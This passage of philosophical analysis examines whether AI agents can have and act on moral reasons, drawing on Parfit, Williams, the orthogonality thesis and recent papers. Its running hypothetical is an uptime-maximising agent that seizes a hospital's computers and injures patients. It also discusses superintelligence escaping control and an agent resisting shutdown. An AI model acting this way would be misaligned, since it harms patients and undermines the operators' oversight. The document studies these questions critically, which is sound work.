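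The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that talk of objective values made no sense. He asked his readers to imagine one world with objective values and another without them, in which people care about exactly the same things, and to say how the two worlds differ. Parfit answers with an analogy. Suppose someone thinks that 5 + 3 = 8 is true only because people who add 3 to 5 nearly always get 8. He might ask us to imagine a world like ours except that arithmetical truths are not necessary there, and point out that mathematicians would get the same answers. But if arithmetical truths are necessary, no such world is possible. Similarly, if suffering is bad, it is bad in every possible world, so one of Hare's two worlds is impossible.

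Parfit uses this to defend the coherence of objectivism, not to prove that objectivism is true. Part of Hare's point still holds, since we could not find out whether suffering is objectively bad by watching how agents behave. An agent indifferent to patients would take the hospital's capacity whether or not their suffering was objectively bad.

### Williams's argument that reasons depend on motivation

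Many people find each of three claims plausible, but the claims cannot all be true. The first is that harming the patients is wrong for any agent, whatever it wants. The second is that an action is wrong for an agent only if the agent has a reason not to do it. The third is that an agent has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve one of the agent's desires. Error theorists reject the first claim, and Foot rejected the second in 1972. Objectivists reject the third, so they must answer Bernard Williams's argument that all of an agent's reasons depend on its motivations.

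On the usual reading, Williams argues that a fact can be a reason for someone only if it could motivate him, that nobody is motivated without a desire, and that reasons therefore depend on desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two weaknesses in this argument. Many philosophers think that beliefs can motivate people without a desire. The argument also depends on what "could" means. If it means that the fact would motivate the agent if he were rational or virtuous, he might have the reason without any relevant desire, because lacking that desire may itself be a failure of rationality or virtue. If it means that the fact could motivate him given his existing psychology, the first step already assumes Williams's conclusion.

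Finlay instead reads Williams as holding that a reason for an action is something that would explain why the agent did it, or was inclined to, if he deliberated soundly and without error or ignorance. Williams's example is Owen Wingrave, whose family wants him to join the army because military service is a family tradition. If Owen came to believe that the tradition was a reason to enlist, that belief might lead him to enlist. But if the tradition itself could never move him, it would not explain his enlisting, and his belief would be false.

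The same point applies to machines. Developers might train an agent to comply with whatever it classifies as a reason. If the agent classified the patients' injuries as a reason, it would leave the hospital alone. Williams could accept this and still deny that the injuries were a reason for the agent, because only the classification motivated it.

Objectivists reply that Williams has the wrong concept of a reason. Perhaps a reason explains why *to* do something, even if it would never explain why anyone does it. The patients' injuries explain why to stay out of the hospital's computers, even if they will never explain anything the agent does. Parfit thinks his opponents confuse normative force with motivating force. In *Reasons and motivation* (1997), he concludes that we should regard all reasons as external, meaning independent of our motivations.

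Williams and Parfit may not be disagreeing about the same thing. Queloz, in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, asks whether Williams was offering people a test for what they have reason to do, as Scanlon assumed, or describing from the outside what makes it true that agents have reasons. If Williams was only explaining one use of the word "reason", Parfit can agree that an agent devoted to uptime has no reason in that sense to spare the patients, and still say that it has one in his own sense.

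Williams also had an account of why we blame people who seem to have no motive to behave better. Most people want others to respect them, so blaming someone can give him a reason he lacked before. Blaming an agent that wants only to keep a service running would not give it such a reason.

### The orthogonality thesis

Even if the patients' suffering is a reason, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis suggests that we can't count on a very intelligent agent to recognise it and act on it. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, where intelligence means skill at achieving whatever goals the agent has.

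In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis because he thinks it is false taken literally. An agent that wanted to be much less efficient would not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any agent that had it. Armstrong excludes such goals and claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

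Armstrong starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that is about as good as any agent can be at maximising whatever reward signal it is given. No real computer could run AIXI, but an agent with its unlimited resources could design the best physically possible machine for pursuing its goal, and that machine could exist. Someone who denies the thesis for a particular goal must therefore hold that no efficient machine could have that goal, that a human society with huge resources and a million years would fail to build one, and that no training or evolution could produce one. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

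Armstrong is more cautious about the machines that people could build. If an agent has a separate utility function, its designers can replace that function with any other. Many designs have no separate utility function, but human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and Armstrong thinks we could probably build a machine with any goal that a human has had. He concludes that high intelligence constrains an agent's goals extremely little, though he does not claim to have proved the stronger thesis for machines we could build.

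Armstrong sets moral realism aside, saying that philosophers disagree about what it means and cannot currently settle the matter empirically. This omission does not weaken his argument against someone like Parfit, because Parfit's claims about what counts against an action do not imply that every intelligent agent will respond to those considerations. Armstrong's real opponent thinks that a sufficiently intelligent agent would see what is worth doing and do it. She could reply that AIXI is very good at collecting reward but is not intelligent in the full sense.

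### Whether intelligence brings moral insight

An online essay, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, argues against Armstrong that intelligence tends to produce true beliefs, so if there are moral truths, it will tend to produce true moral beliefs. The essay adds that believing something is wrong is a good reason and a motive not to do it, and concludes that superintelligent agents will probably be moral.

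One reader objected that each step describes only a tendency, which other factors could outweigh. If three independent steps each had a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all three held would be only about 34%. The step from true beliefs in general to true moral beliefs is especially doubtful if moral truths are as Parfit describes them. The AI agent can correct a mistake about the hospital's network when its intrusion fails, but if it is wrong about whether suffering matters, nothing goes wrong by its own standards. Mathematics is a better comparison, because we don't learn that 5 + 3 = 8 by experiment, but mathematicians can check one another's proofs from shared axioms. An agent with different moral starting points might reason faultlessly to different conclusions.

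Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, answers several more careful challenges. In one, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) argue that the case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a machine could escape our control requires that it surpass us in general, while the claim that it could have any goal requires that intelligence mean only skill at pursuing given goals. But people can also ask whether their goals are sensible. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine that surpassed us in general could do this too, and should be able to recognise that making paperclips is not worthwhile. They therefore reject the orthogonality thesis only in the sense of "intelligence" that the argument for existential risk requires.

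Dung replies that the thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers and have no interest in following them. It might also be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it, because the change would be a loss by the standard of its current goal. Dung also notes that an AI might overpower humanity without being superintelligent, by being better than people in a few strategically important areas. This seems to answer the charge about two senses of "intelligence", since an agent that is good at breaking into computers can raid a hospital even if it is bad at assessing goals.

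Southan and colleagues deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals, so they would dispute Dung's point about motive. But even if they are right, an agent that merely lets a goal lapse has not recognised a reason against it.

People revise their final goals, so Dung has to explain why a superintelligence would not. He suggests that a machine's final goal may be like our basic drives for food and oxygen, which we do not revise. The comparison is only partly convincing, because hunger strikers refuse food for the sake of a cause, though they still feel hungry. He also suggests that the process that sets an AI system's goals may be separate from its reasoning in a way that has no parallel in people.

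In a subtler challenge, Peter Railton (2020) proposes that learning to respond to morally relevant features of a situation and learning to respond to other features depend on each other. He cites evidence such as the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, developers might be unable to stop an agent from responding to moral features without seriously damaging its general ability to solve problems. Railton claims only that the two capacities may normally develop together, not that every superintelligence must be moral.

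Being responsive to people's suffering may include being moved by it, so distinguishing moral understanding from moral motivation is not an adequate reply to Railton. Dung's better reply is that critics must show that an agent needs particular final goals to learn certain skills. Evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its developers specify, suggests that it does not, because systems become very good at maximising almost any reward, including badly specified ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely because doing so collected points. But these are narrow skills, and Dung leaves open whether developers could use just any reward to train an agent to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If they could not, Railton might be partly right.

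The last challenge that Dung considers comes from Olle Häggström (2018), who combines three claims: there are objective moral truths, we can know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. The third claim is a form of internalism, but it differs from Williams's view because it concerns moral judgements rather than reasons. On this view, a superintelligence would know the moral truths, so it would judge correctly what it ought to do and be motivated to do it.

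In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards internalism. Dung thinks that realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so fewer may hold both views than these figures suggest. Many internalists also say only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, which a superintelligence might not be. Even when a moral judgement motivates an agent, other motives can outweigh it.

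Dung argues that Häggström's conclusion does not follow even from the strongest internalism. Strong internalists accept that there could be an amoralist, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice and is completely unmoved by it. They say that she isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because she uses "wrong" only to report what other people call wrong. They can also accept that a machine might say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone. They would say only that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, and Dung remarks that this gives no reassurance.

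Häggström could answer that a machine that cannot make moral judgements lacks some knowledge, and so is not superintelligent. But this only changes what we call the machine. It could still predict people's behaviour, break into their computers and carry out its plans.

### Designing machines to respond to reasons

If intelligence does not guarantee good goals, developers could try to build agents that respond to reasons. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, propose that machines should reason about which ends to adopt as well as how to achieve them. They start from the work of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who criticises the standard practice of giving machines fixed objectives. Russell wants machines to pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Such a machine has an incentive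 to ask for guidance and to let people switch it off.

In the hospital case, a machine that was uncertain about its operator's wishes would ask her before taking the capacity. If she said the patients didn't matter to her, and the machine considered only her wishes, it would have no further reason to hesitate. Wright and Sparks therefore want machines to judge for themselves which ends are good. They hold that a machine that doesn't do what there is good normative reason to do isn't really intelligent, however well it satisfies human preferences. They do not claim that a machine that judged ends for itself would have the freedom Kantian autonomy requires.

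Calling the other machines unintelligent does not make them less capable, so the proposal has to be judged as a design. Wright and Sparks think the design would explain why machines should be uncertain about our ends and what kind of uncertainty they need. But a machine that is uncertain what is worth doing has reason to consult people only if it thinks they might know better. One that trusted its own moral judgement more than ours might resist being switched off. Developers would also have to teach the machine what counts as a reason, presumably with examples they had chosen, and it could learn their mistakes.

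### When a reason applies but does not move the agent

Even if Parfit is right about reasons, an agent will not necessarily act on them. He describes someone who jumps into a canal without noticing that it is frozen. The ice was a reason not to jump, but it could not motivate him because he did not know about it. A warning might have stopped him.

The AI agent already knows that the patients will suffer, so a warning would not give it new information. It might correctly state that their suffering counts decisively against the plan, then carry out the plan because nothing connects that statement to its choice. Parfit would say that the agent still has a reason not to do so, while Williams would deny this if the suffering could not move the agent however well it deliberated. They could still agree about everything the agent will do and about what its developers would have to change to protect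 the patients.

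## Whether an AI agent can have reasons and act on them

Parfit and Williams disagree about whether the patients' suffering can give an agent a reason if it could never motivate that agent. Both were writing about people, and a computer system may fall short of a person in ways neither considered. It may have no desires for a plan to serve. It may be the wrong kind of thing to have reasons. Or it may have a reason to spare the patients but be unable to recognise it or act on it. Engineers could correct some of these shortcomings, but perhaps not all.

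### Whether an objective is a desire

According to Olson and Schroeder, the agent has a reason to take the hospital's capacity only if it desires something that taking the capacity would promote. An AI agent's "objective" can be a reward function, a trained disposition or an instruction. It is not obvious that any of these is a desire, although people often say that an agent wants to do what its developers trained it to do or what its operator told it to do.

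Philosophers disagree about what a desire is. Semler (2025) explains in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that the popular Humean account defines a desire by its function of combining with beliefs to produce action. If Thea wants a marker to write on a whiteboard, her desire leads her to look for one, but it need not feel like anything. On pleasure-based theories, wanting something involves enjoying it or looking forward to it, so a system without feelings has no desires. Semler repeats a standard objection that if getting what we want causes the pleasure, the pleasure can't be the desire, because causes are distinct from their effects. The objection works against a theory that identifies desire with the pleasure of getting something, but less well against one that identifies it with pleasant anticipation.

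If a pleasure-based theory is correct and the agent feels nothing, desire-based theories of reasons imply that it has no reason to choose either plan. On the functional account, whether it has a reason depends on what kind of objective it has.

A reward function is a formula that scores a system's behaviour during training, so that a program can adjust the system towards higher scores. It usually stops running when training ends. It helps to explain why the agent behaves as it does, much as natural selection helps to explain why people like sugar, but it is not a state of the agent that combines with its beliefs to produce action. Sekatskaya (2026) similarly argues in *Against Coercion* that people who dismiss language models as mere text predictors confuse the training objective with the mechanism that training produces. An agent that computes a score for each plan while deciding is an exception,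 like the expected-utility maximiser that gives the hospital plan 95 and the supplier 80. Its scores combine with its beliefs to produce action, so they function as desires.

A trained disposition is a better candidate, but some dispositions are only reflexes. Suppose training has given an agent the habit of requesting the hospital's computers whenever traffic rises, and it would keep requesting them after learning that the hospital had switched them off. It would be odd to say that this agent wants to keep the service up, because an agent that wanted this would look for capacity elsewhere. *Discovering Agents* defines agents by this kind of flexibility, as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. A smoke detector doesn't meet this definition, because it would still sound if its siren somehow fed the fire. Unlike the agent with this habit, the agent in the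 hospital case compares plans by their effects, so it does meet the definition.

An instruction does not by itself make anyone want to follow it. A soldier ordered to hold a bridge may want to hold it because she wants to obey. Similarly, "keep the service running" affects a language model only because training has disposed the model to do what operators ask. The model then wants uptime as Thea wants the marker, for the sake of something else. If the agent ultimately wants to do what its operator would approve of, and she would be appalled by the raid, it has a hypothetical reason to leave the hospital alone, or at least to ask her. It has no such reason if it wants uptime for its own sake, or wants only to satisfy the literal wording of her request.

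Even so, a functional desire may not be enough to give an agent reasons. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he finds off. The man doesn't want to hear anything and sees nothing good about radios being on. His disposition combines with his beliefs to produce action, but it is hard to believe that it gives him any reason to turn on a radio. An agent with a bare drive towards uptime seems very similar. Schroeder answers that a desire must also direct the agent's attention to facts that bear on its object. An AI system could probably meet that requirement too, and it is unclear why directed attention would create a reason if the drive did not. Olson avoids the problem because he takes the claim that the man has a reason to turn on the radio to mean only that doing so would satisfy his drive.

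### Reasons for smoke detectors

If Watkins is right, the agent may have reasons whether or not it wants anything. The argument is as follows:

1. On the standard picture, there are normative reasons only for things that can do at least rudimentary practical reasoning.
2. There are reasons for a smoke detector to sound when exposed to smoke, and for a Venus flytrap to close around an insect.
3. Neither can do any practical reasoning.
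4. So the standard picture is false, and we should not define reasons by the part they play in practical reasoning.

One typical target, Paakkunainen's *Can There Be Government House Reasons for Action?* (2017), argues that normative reasons are premises in good practical reasoning. On this theory, the patients' injuries are a reason against the hospital plan if good, well-informed deliberation would take them into account. A smoke detector does not deliberate, so nothing can be a reason for it in this sense. Watkins, in *Within 'Reason'*, starts instead from how much reason there is for something to be done, and explains particular reasons in terms of that. That amount does not depend on anyone's ability to deliberate, so there can be reason for a smoke detector to sound.

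The second premise is more open to question. When we say that there is a reason for the detector to sound, we may mean only that people have reason to want it to sound and to build it so that it does. The flytrap is harder to explain this way, because nobody built it and nobody need care whether it eats. But perhaps we mean only that the trap's function is to close, or that the plant needs food. We can say in the same sense that a good parasite drains its host.

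If the reason for the detector to sound comes from what the device is for, then there also seems to be a reason for a landmine to explode when a child steps on it. An agent built to keep a service running would likewise have a reason to take the hospital's capacity, and the injuries would give it no reason to refrain. But perhaps the reason for the detector to sound is that the noise saves lives. In that case there is no reason for the mine to explode, and there is a reason for the agent to leave the hospital's capacity alone.

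The second answer may produce too many reasons. If saving lives is enough, there is a reason for a falling rock to miss a hiker, which few people would accept. A defender of Watkins could reply that there are reasons only for things that can respond to their circumstances, which includes a smoke detector but not a rock. The AI agent would easily meet this condition. So if the argument succeeds, the agent could have a reason to spare the patients even if it can't deliberate. Whether it does would still depend on whether its reasons come from its function or from the value of what it does.

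### Reasons and a shared form of life

Graff is concerned with moral reasons in particular, and argues roughly as follows:

1. None of the main accounts of reasons gives a convincing answer to the question whether AI systems can have moral reasons.
2. A more plausible account, drawn from Ludwig Wittgenstein, ties moral reasons to a form of life, meaning the activities and reactions that people share and that allow them to make sense of one another.
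3. AI systems that exist now, or may exist in the foreseeable future, do not share our form of life.
4. So these systems have no moral reasons.

According to Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff*, people can make moral choices because they belong to a community whose members learn from one another and hold one another responsible. AI systems are not fully part of that community.

In Wittgenstein's best-known illustration, a pupil learns to count in twos. He writes 1,000, then 1,004, then 1,008, and insists he is going on in the same way. Every example his teacher gave him fits his rule as well as hers. Stating the rule again won't help, because he can misunderstand the statement too. On one common reading, most pupils go on correctly because they and their teachers find the same continuations natural.

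In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) applies this idea to machines that learn morality from examples. The paper considers a healthcare robot that must decide whether to alert a patient's family. The right decision depends on whether the patient can make his own decisions, whether his relatives are overbearing, and much else. Relatives can show appropriate concern through their tone of voice or how often they visit, and Graff doubts that any finite set of rules could cover all the ways of showing it. Learning from examples avoids the need for a complete set of rules, but a machine may generalise from them as the pupil did. An agent that has learned from a thousand examples not to disrupt hospitals might still take computers from a dialysis clinic, because none of the examples mentioned dialysis clinics.

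This is a good reason to be wary of such an agent, but it concerns the agent's competence. A badly brought-up adult may also draw the wrong lessons from examples, but we don't conclude that he has no reason to avoid hurting people. To show that the agent has no moral reasons, Graff must also claim that only those who share the practice have them.

An objectivist will reject that claim. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, imagines TJ, an extraterrestrial whose body scientists don't understand, but who speaks English and interacts with people. Suppose TJ knows that taking the hospital's capacity will injure patients, and takes it anyway to power a radio. TJ seems to have had a reason not to, despite not growing up in a human community. Graff could answer that anyone who can discuss suffering with us shares enough of our form of life. But language models can discuss suffering too,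 so Graff would need to explain what they lack that TJ has.

Others accept that social practice matters and are more optimistic about machines. *Nonhuman Moral Agency* suggests that attributing moral agency to animals and AI systems is more plausible than people commonly assume if we consider an entity's place in social life as well as its inner features. People already correct AI agents and complain about what they do. If these practices develop far enough, AI systems might come to share our form of life without much change in how they work. But correcting a machine is different from holding it responsible, and if the agent treats a complaint only as a signal to adjust its behaviour, it is doubtful that complaining brings it into a moral community.

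Watkins and Graff do not strictly contradict each other, since there could be normative reasons for a smoke detector to sound but no moral ones. It is harder to separate the two in the hospital case. If the patients' injuries give the agent a reason against the plan, it is not clear what we add by denying that this reason is moral, except perhaps that nobody should blame the agent for ignoring it.

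### Having a reason without being able to act on it

Williams held that someone has a normative reason to do something only if they could do it for that reason. If he was right, and a defect makes the agent unable ever to be motivated by the patients' injuries, then those injuries give it no normative reason.

Schroeder gives an apparent counterexample to Williams's claim. Nate hates parties, except for successful surprise parties in his honour, and his friends are waiting in the next room to give him one. The party is a reason for him to go in. But he can't go in *because* of the party, since finding out about it would ruin the surprise. Sinclair (2016) defends Williams's claim against this example in *On the Connection between Normative Reasons and the Possibility of Acting*.

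If that defence fails, someone can have a particular reason without being able to act on it, and the patients' injuries might be a reason for the agent even if its design prevents them from affecting what it does. But Nate can act on plenty of other reasons, so his case would still not show that something that can never act on any reason could have one.

### Acting from beliefs and desires

To act for a reason, an agent must be able to act. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree and describe seven capacities that constitute it. An agent can represent its surroundings and options, pursue goals, attach expected values to its options, choose among them, plan and monitor what it does, learn from unexpected outcomes, and do all this more or less independently. A sponge larva that swims towards light and dodges threats has a little agency, as does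 a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. A grain of sand in a current has none, even if it follows the same path as the larva.

The agent in the hospital case would do well on nearly every measure but is weak on independence, because somebody else chose its goal. Chai and Railton say that most current AI agents likewise form their own plans and sub-goals but take their final goals from people. They add that more sophisticated agents have further capacities, including self-reflection, evaluation and self-regulation in light of norms. An agent whose goal doesn't mention patients would need some capacity of this kind to hold back for their sake. Without it, better planning and faster learning only help the agent get into the hospital's systems.

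Semler asks what an agent needs to be a moral agent, and discusses four capacities: action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. The main thesis is that a system could have all four without phenomenal consciousness, that is, without there being anything it is like to be that system. It would still need access consciousness, which means that its memory and reasoning can use the information in its mental states. The agent in the hospital case already uses its information about the patients when it predicts the effects of a plan. So if Semler is right, a lack of feeling does not prevent the agent from acting on that information.

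"Action" here means intentional action, which is behavior caused in the right way by beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler argues that none of these has to involve feeling. For example, Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country helps to explain why she takes her passport to Zurich, but believing it doesn't feel like anything to her.

A machine could act intentionally, but it is disputed whether any existing machine does. Semler argues in a thesis that existing AI systems do not, because they have no mental states on either of two leading views. On the first, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it makes sense of its behaviour. On the second, it must have internal representations of the right kind. Sekatskaya argues instead that a system has beliefs and desires if its internal states play the same causal roles as human beliefs and desires. As evidence, Sekatskaya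 cites the finding by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) that Claude models do complex reasoning in a shared internal workspace, which researchers can partly decode and which affects what the models do next.

It may be very hard to settle whether an AI agent can have reasons and act on them by looking inside the system. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) discusses probes that are supposed to detect whether a language model believes a sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that such probes fail to generalise even to negated sentences. It is also hard to identify an agent's attitude towards what it represents. If we found a brain state that represented the dog being on the mat, we would still have to find out whether the person believed this, wanted it or dreaded it. Similarly, decoding the concept of an injured patient from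 an AI agent's workspace would not tell us whether the agent was averse to the injury or merely taking note of it.

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) doubts that machine-learning models have motivating reasons. Graff argues against the suggestion that tools for explaining a model's classifications reveal the model's reasons for them. On causal or dispositional views, a motivating reason involves a normative attitude, such as taking something to favour a decision, and it is unclear how the states of a black-box model could amount to such an attitude. On interpretative views, giving someone's reason means showing the decision in a positive light from their own perspective, but these models have no recognisable concerns that could provide such a perspective.

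The second argument is more convincing for a system that sorts loan applications than for the agent in the hospital case, because that agent pursues one aim through many changes of plan. If an engineer explains that the agent took the hospital's computers because they offered a better chance of staying online, the engineer has described a concern that anybody can recognise. The first argument applies to both systems, since an agent can pick the plan with the higher score without regarding anything as counting in favour of that plan.

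### Recognising moral reasons

Toddlers can act, but Semler does not count them as moral agents because they lack moral concepts. Having a concept means being able to use it accurately and in new combinations. For example, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. A moral agent must probably also be able to tell moral norms from conventional ones. The hospital agent might need to recognize that a change in the operator's policy could make it acceptable to skip a security form, but not to injure patients.

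A critic of Semler might say that an agent that has never felt pain cannot fully grasp what is bad about it, however well it uses the word. The agent would then know that the patients will be in pain much as a person blind from birth knows that blood is red. But a blind person can still stop at a traffic light if someone tells her that it has turned red. Likewise, the agent could leave the hospital alone because the plan would cause pain, even without fully grasping what is bad about pain.

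On a widely used account by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, an agent is *weakly* reasons-responsive if, in at least one possible situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. Sekatskaya argues that language models arguably show some of this responsiveness already. Developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. Someone asked to judge a friend's mediocre novel cannot be both a perfectly honest critic and a helpful friend, so they have to compromise. No fixed algorithm could handle all such cases, so a model must track what its users want and weigh the aims against each other in context. Sekatskaya then asks why a system that can respond to other people's reasons could not respond to its own.

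The conclusion is plausible, but weak responsiveness requires very little. The agent in the hospital case would buy from the supplier if it learned that the hospital's computers offered only a 70% chance of success, so it recognises a sufficient reason to act differently in at least one situation. But it would not change its plan if it learned that twice as many patients would suffer. Fischer and Ravizza think that moral responsibility requires an intelligible pattern of recognising reasons, including some moral ones.

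The step from other people's reasons to one's own is also doubtful. A con artist closely tracks what his victims want, but treats it only as information about how to cheat them. Similarly, the agent could predict that the patients want to live and not treat this as a reason for anything. A language model that has learned to weigh harm against helpfulness is a better candidate for having such reasons, because information about harm can change what it does. Researchers could test how far this goes by checking whether its choices vary with the number and severity of the injuries, and stay the same when only the wording changes.

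In a January 2025 thesis, Semler concludes that existing systems have only a minimal level of the competence that moral agency requires. That conclusion may not hold for newer models, even if Semler's conditions for moral agency are correct. Semler also distinguishes agents whose actions can be wrong from agents that are morally responsible, so an AI agent might act wrongly in raiding the hospital without being to blame for it.

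Good conduct alone does not show that an agent can recognise moral reasons. Graff calls a system functionally moral if it is not a full moral agent but does the right thing reliably enough in some range of situations, and points out that a good record may be luck. Suppose the supplier has offered a 96% chance of success for a year, while the hospital has offered 95%. An agent whose only goal is uptime would have chosen the supplier every time and left the hospital alone.

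Graff thinks that full moral competence requires moral sensitivity, a practical skill of seeing which features of a situation matter and how. People learn it through guided practice, as they learn to improvise jazz, and often use it without explicit reasoning. Machines that follow fixed rules lack this skill. Language models avoid that limitation because they pick up many features of a situation that no programmer has listed, so the argument against them depends on the risk that they generalise wrongly. Graff allows that functionally moral systems may be feasible in limited domains. An agent that only acquires computing capacity works in a fairly narrow domain, so it might qualify if its developers trained it to consider the people who depend on the computers.

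### Standing back from the objective

An agent might recognise that the injuries count against its plan and still be unable to do anything except pursue its objective. Silverstein, in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, distinguishes the ability to deliberate and act on the result from the ability to respond to reasons *as* reasons. Many theorists think these abilities go together, so that anyone who deliberates must regard some consideration as a justification. Silverstein looks for ways to avoid that conclusion. An agent with a harm penalty of 20 buys from the supplier because the injuries lower the score of the hospital plan. If responding to a reason requires regarding it as one, this agent is responding to the score and not to the injuries that lower it.

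Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, sets a demanding standard of this kind for agents that deserve moral praise. They must endorse moral rules, which means following them because they consider them valid, rather than from fear of punishment or a hardwired disposition to comply. To endorse a rule, an agent needs beliefs about its own beliefs and desires, and it must be able to decide whether those beliefs and desires are good reasons to act. A hungry animal wants food but can't consider whether its hunger is a good reason to take another animal's meal. The agent in the hospital case likewise can't consider whether uptime is a good reason to act.

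A Humean might object that a belief about what morality requires cannot move an agent without a desire. Podschwadek replies that even if desires supply the motivation, beliefs can still be among an agent's reasons. This reply draws on Williams's idea of a set of motivations, which can contain plans and beliefs as well as desires. An engineer who gives an agent moral beliefs may therefore also have to connect them to whatever drives its choices.

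Podschwadek argues that an agent that can endorse moral rules can also reject them. It might decide that the rules give it no reason to act after noticing that they are incomplete or conflict with one another. On this view, developers cannot build an agent that deserves moral praise and also guarantee that it will behave well. This resembles Korsgaard's view that it must be possible to violate a norm. But people who could not bring themselves to do wrong, such as a nurse who is incapable of abandoning a patient, often seem no less praiseworthy for that. If an agent's endorsement can be so firm that it could not really act otherwise, praiseworthiness and reliability may conflict less than Podschwadek suggests, though the agent would still have to reach its endorsement by reflection.

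*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025) describes AI systems as not responsive to reasons, and identifies two limits of agents that decide by optimising. The first is that they cannot tell when a choice is hard. Suppose the harm penalty is exactly 15, so that both plans score 80. If the hospital plan's chance of success rises by a hundredth of a percentage point, the agent takes the hospital's capacity. Now suppose a person must choose between injuring patients and letting an emergency telephone line fail, and can't say that either is better. An improvement that small would not settle the choice for her, which shows that she did not regard the options as equally good. Philosophers call such options incommensurable.

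An agent that gives each option a single score can't represent this, because either one score is higher or the two are equal. It could instead list every option that no other option beats on all objectives. But that list would also include options that are easy to compare. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on it, since each does better on one objective.

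The second limit is that even an agent that noticed a hard choice could not resolve it as people do. Wang argues that an AI agent lacks the autonomy to revise its own objectives, as a person can by deliberating until she comes to prefer one of the options. This limit is the more serious one for the patients. Someone who has settled how much lives matter may never find the choice hard, and can still respond well to the reasons for protecting lives. But an agent that can't revise its objective won't come to care about patients by thinking about them. Wang notes that the argument about optimisation does not carry over directly to large language models, which can consider several objectives and state that a choice is hard.

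### Testing for commitment

A person can be committed to a norm and still violate it. Someone who thinks she should do more about climate change may be committed to doing more, even though she does little, if she is ready to criticise herself and try harder. Someone can also be disposed to do something without being committed to it. A person who is likely to become addicted to social media need not think she ought to use it. Fleig-Goldstein uses this difference to separate agents that we can hold responsible from systems that merely conform. If an agent committed to protecting patients raids the hospital, we can blame it, whereas an agent that does so without that commitment is incompetent and should be repaired, as a thermostat would be.

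Fleig-Goldstein proposes a behavioural test for commitment. On this test, a system is committed to an aim if and only if it has a *meta-reflective* capacity towards that aim, meaning that when its internal resources change, it adapts its way of thinking so that it still pursues the aim as well as those resources allow. The more resources it can lose while still adapting in this way, the stronger its commitment. Experimenters can test for this without knowing what the system believes, just as a recall test can show how much memory someone has without showing where in the brain it is.

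Suppose the agent normally simulates how each plan would affect everyone involved, and an experimenter halves its computing time. An agent committed to protecting patients would switch to a cruder method, such as refusing any plan that involves a medical network. An agent that merely conformed might start the usual simulation, run out of time and go ahead with the raid.

An agent can pass the test whatever its aim is. If the hospital agent finds faster ways to search for capacity when its memory runs low, it counts as committed to uptime, but this doesn't show that uptime is worth pursuing or that the agent has any commitment to the patients. It is also doubtful that passing the test is enough for commitment. A database that switches to a search method that needs less memory when memory is short adapts similarly, but it doesn't criticise itself or accept criticism from anyone else. Fleig-Goldstein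 can say that the database's commitment is too weak to make it accountable. But a database that adapted to far more severe limits still wouldn't be accepting criticism.

### What a change of design could remedy

A defect may remove the agent's reason to spare the patients, or only its ability to act on that reason, depending partly on which theory of reasons is correct.

| What the agent may lack | Effect on its reason to spare the patients | Could a new design supply it? |
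|---|---|---|
| A desire that sparing them would serve | It has no reason, on desire-based theories | Yes, if training can make it averse to injuries |
| Feelings | It has no desires, and so no desire-based reasons, if desire requires pleasure | Nobody knows |
| A shared form of life | It has no moral reason, according to Graff | Not by itself, since people would also have to include it in their practices |
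| Beliefs and intentions | It cannot act for the reason | In principle, according to Semler |
| Moral concepts and sensitivity | It cannot recognise the reason | At least in limited domains |
| The ability to question its objective | It cannot act on the reason when the objective conflicts with it | Perhaps, but it might then question moral rules too |
| Commitment to the patients' safety | It may fail to act on the reason under pressure | Perhaps, and experimenters could test for it |

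Someone who agrees with Williams will say that the defects in the lower part of the table can remove the reason as well. On this view, a developer could give the agent a new reason by making it possible for the injuries to motivate it.

The easiest change is to train the agent to be averse to injuries. On a desire-based theory, this aversion gives the agent a reason to avoid them, and it probably also makes the agent do so. But the training doesn't make the agent question its objective or share our form of life, so Graff and Podschwadek would still deny that it acts for moral reasons that it endorses. Letting the agent revise its objectives might bring it closer to acting for such reasons, but Wang warns that granting AI this much autonomy involves trade-offs that are hard to assess. Reflecting on its aims could lead the agent to care about the patients, but it might also lead it to stop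 caring about them.

A developer who wants only to keep the patients safe could leave the agent without moral reasons and block its access to medical networks. But Semler thinks it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to a system that cannot act for reasons, even if its outputs are reliable and accurate, because this replaces a moral action with a mere behaviour. On this view, the operator acts wrongly if she lets the agent decide whether patients get hurt, even if the agent always buys from the supplier.

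## How present AI agents treat harmful means

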